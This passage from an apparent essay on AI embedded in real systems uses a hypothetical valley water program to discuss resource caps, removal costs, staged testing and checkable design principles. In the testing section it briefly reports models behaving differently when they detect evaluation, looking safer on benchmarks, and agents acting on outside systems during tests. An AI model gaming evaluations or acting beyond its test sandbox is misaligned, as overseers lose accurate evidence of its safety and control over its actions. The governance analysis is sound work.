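In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace many of these problems to the economy in which companies build AI. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects the growth of national income as a goal for rich countries. They argue that an AI system developed to serve endless growth could pursue it even when this harms people.

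One proposal is to satisfice instead of optimise. Satisficing here means meeting several thresholds at once, where a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" lists such thresholds. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things such as health and education, and its outer ring marks the most pressure that the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can bear.

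Suppose the farms in the river valley need at least 80 million cubic metres of water per season and the wetland needs at least 30 million. If the river supplies 120 million, the program can give the farms anything from 80 to 90 million, and it gains nothing by making them use more. If a drought cuts the supply to 100 million, no division meets both thresholds. The rule then doesn't determine how to divide the water, and people have to decide who goes short.

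Satisficing may also fail to stop a program from optimising. A program that ranks its plans by how likely they are to meet the thresholds has an incentive to hoard water all spring to raise that probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

Resource caps limit how much a system can use, whatever its objective. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use and budgets for computing power. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each answer and lower prices triple demand, total energy use rises by half. With a cap at the old level, the number of answers can only double. O'Neill and colleagues also propose taxes on environmental damage, which would discourage wasteful uses without setting a fixed limit.

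A cap in one country could push data centres into another, and companies that accept limits face the same competitive pressure as AI groups that spend money on people's welfare. A cap on electricity also does little to control what a program does with it, since a small computer can run all the gates on a river. O'Neill and colleagues argue for these policies but don't test them on AI.

### Changing or removing a system after deployment

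Embedded design can make some corrections easier. Suppose five districts in a valley each run a different water program. A fault in one program affects only a fifth of the farms, and the other districts show what normal results look like. The people who notice the fault can also fix it without waiting for the whole valley to agree. If the program fails gradually, they have longer to respond, provided they measure the right thing. However, five programs need five inspections, and they offer little protection if they all rely on the same underlying model.

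A failure of ordinary software shows why it helps to have diverse systems and why a faulty component can be hard to remove. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. According to an opinion piece in GeekWire, the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days. An airline that did not use the software was largely unaffected.

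The longer people rely on a system, the more its removal may cost. Suppose a water program does $4 million of damage each season. Removing it in its first year would cost $1 million, and each year of delay would add another $1 million, because experienced staff leave and farmers plant crops that need precisely timed water. In the fifth year, removal would cost $5 million, which is more than the damage from one season. An office that looks only one season ahead would therefore keep a program it knew to be harmful, although ten more seasons of damage would cost $40 million.

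Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, these institutions could stop serving human interests without any AI system seizing power. By then, people might have lost the influence needed to reverse the change.

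One answer, which Großmann attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that people and institutions will continue to shape the effects of AI, as they do with other technologies. Großmann partly agrees, but he points out that institutions also adapt to AI's capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. The disagreement is largely about speed. In the valley, the office can still correct its mistake easily if it discovers the damage in the second year, but after ten years the people who knew how to allot water by hand will be gone.

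Removing a system can also harm the environment it has been managing. *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change* suggests that well-trained AI agents with good monitoring could respond to ecological change faster, and on more evidence, than people can now. If such an agent were protecting a reserve from fire or invasive weeds, switching it off would leave the reserve exposed until people took over. The paper also raises the question of how much direct control over ecosystems people should give to AI agents. That decision also determines how much control people will later have to take back.

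*The Next Ecology*, a forum post, reports that the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 30 June 2026. If this is correct, records of how customers coped would be more informative than any hypothetical example of a valley.

### Testing in isolation first

Because removing an embedded system is risky, there is a strong case for testing it before anyone depends on it. In an isolated test, engineers can restart after a failure, repeat the same situation with one change, and give the system chances to act dangerously without putting anyone at risk. A fault that appears in such a test is a good reason not to deploy the system, however well it might fit into its surroundings.

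Passing an isolated test is weaker evidence than failing one. A water program tested in isolation does not change what farmers plant, and a small group of agents may be below the critical population size. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which could make them look safer than they are. Isolation can also fail. In 2026, agents from several developers acted on outside systems during tests.

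Developers therefore need intermediate steps between the laboratory and full deployment. The water office could first run the program on recorded data, then let it make suggestions that staff can reject, and then give it control of one district. At each step, the office would compare the results with those from a district that does not use the program. Großmann argues for continuous monitoring after that, because a certificate issued once cannot cover an environment that keeps changing.

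### Design principles that people can check

Five principles would make an embedded system easier to correct. An inspector could check each one in the valley:

| Principle | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Bounded influence | The program cannot change a farm's allowance by more than 5 per cent a week, and the limit tightens when the river is low |
| Reversible steps | Staff undo a trial change in one district and time how long the fields and the wetland take to recover |
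| Spare capacity without the AI | Staff allot the water themselves for one week each season and stay within an agreed error |
| Monitoring of the surrounding system | An outside body measures the river, wells and wetland with instruments the program cannot alter |
| Rehearsed removal | The office switches the program off for a day in a dry month and records the losses |

Mathematical results support limiting a system's influence. Retraining settles down if people react weakly enough to predictions, and May's networks are stable if their links are weak enough. But a limit also has to respond to the state of the surroundings. Fishing under the fixed quota emptied the lake because the quota did not fall with the stock. Großmann adds that methods for limiting an agent's side effects work in controlled settings but are much harder to apply in open social ones.

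In Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' simulation of a tipping point, stopping the damage was not enough to restore the ecosystem, which supports taking reversible steps. The CrowdStrike case suggests that the check for reversibility should measure how long the surroundings take to recover, because the software change itself was quick to undo. It is less clear that designers can recognise an irreversible step before they take it.

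There is less evidence for spare capacity. The unaffected airline is a single case, and it had avoided the faulty software instead of keeping a backup for it. May's criterion offers some theoretical support, because a network can have more links and stay stable if its parts recover faster. If each part recovered at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the network with a score of 1.34 would be stable. Spare capacity is also expensive, since the valley has to pay and train people whose skills may never be needed.

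Monitoring the surrounding system has the best support of the five. The full catches from the dying lake and the estimates for self-driving cars both show that a system can succeed by its own measure while its surroundings get worse. Großmann cites a proof that no general method can decide, while a sufficiently capable system is running, whether its next action will cause harm. An instrument in the wetland avoids that problem because it measures damage rather than predicting it, but it may detect the damage too late. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* recommends setting risk thresholds in advance so that crossing one triggers a timely response from regulators. Without such a threshold, people in the valley might spend a season arguing over whether the wetland was dry enough to require action.

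The case for rehearsed removal rests mainly on reasoning. Pérez-Ortiz proposes plans for rollback and decommissioning but does not report trying them. A rehearsal would at least test the spare capacity and the monitoring together, in conditions closer to a real emergency than a written plan can provide. The office would have an incentive to choose a wet day, when farmers could manage without the program, so someone else should pick the date. The farmers would bear most of the losses, so they should have a say in how long the rehearsal lasts. If the losses grow from year to year, the valley is becoming more dependent on the program, and the office can train more staff while people still know how to teach them.
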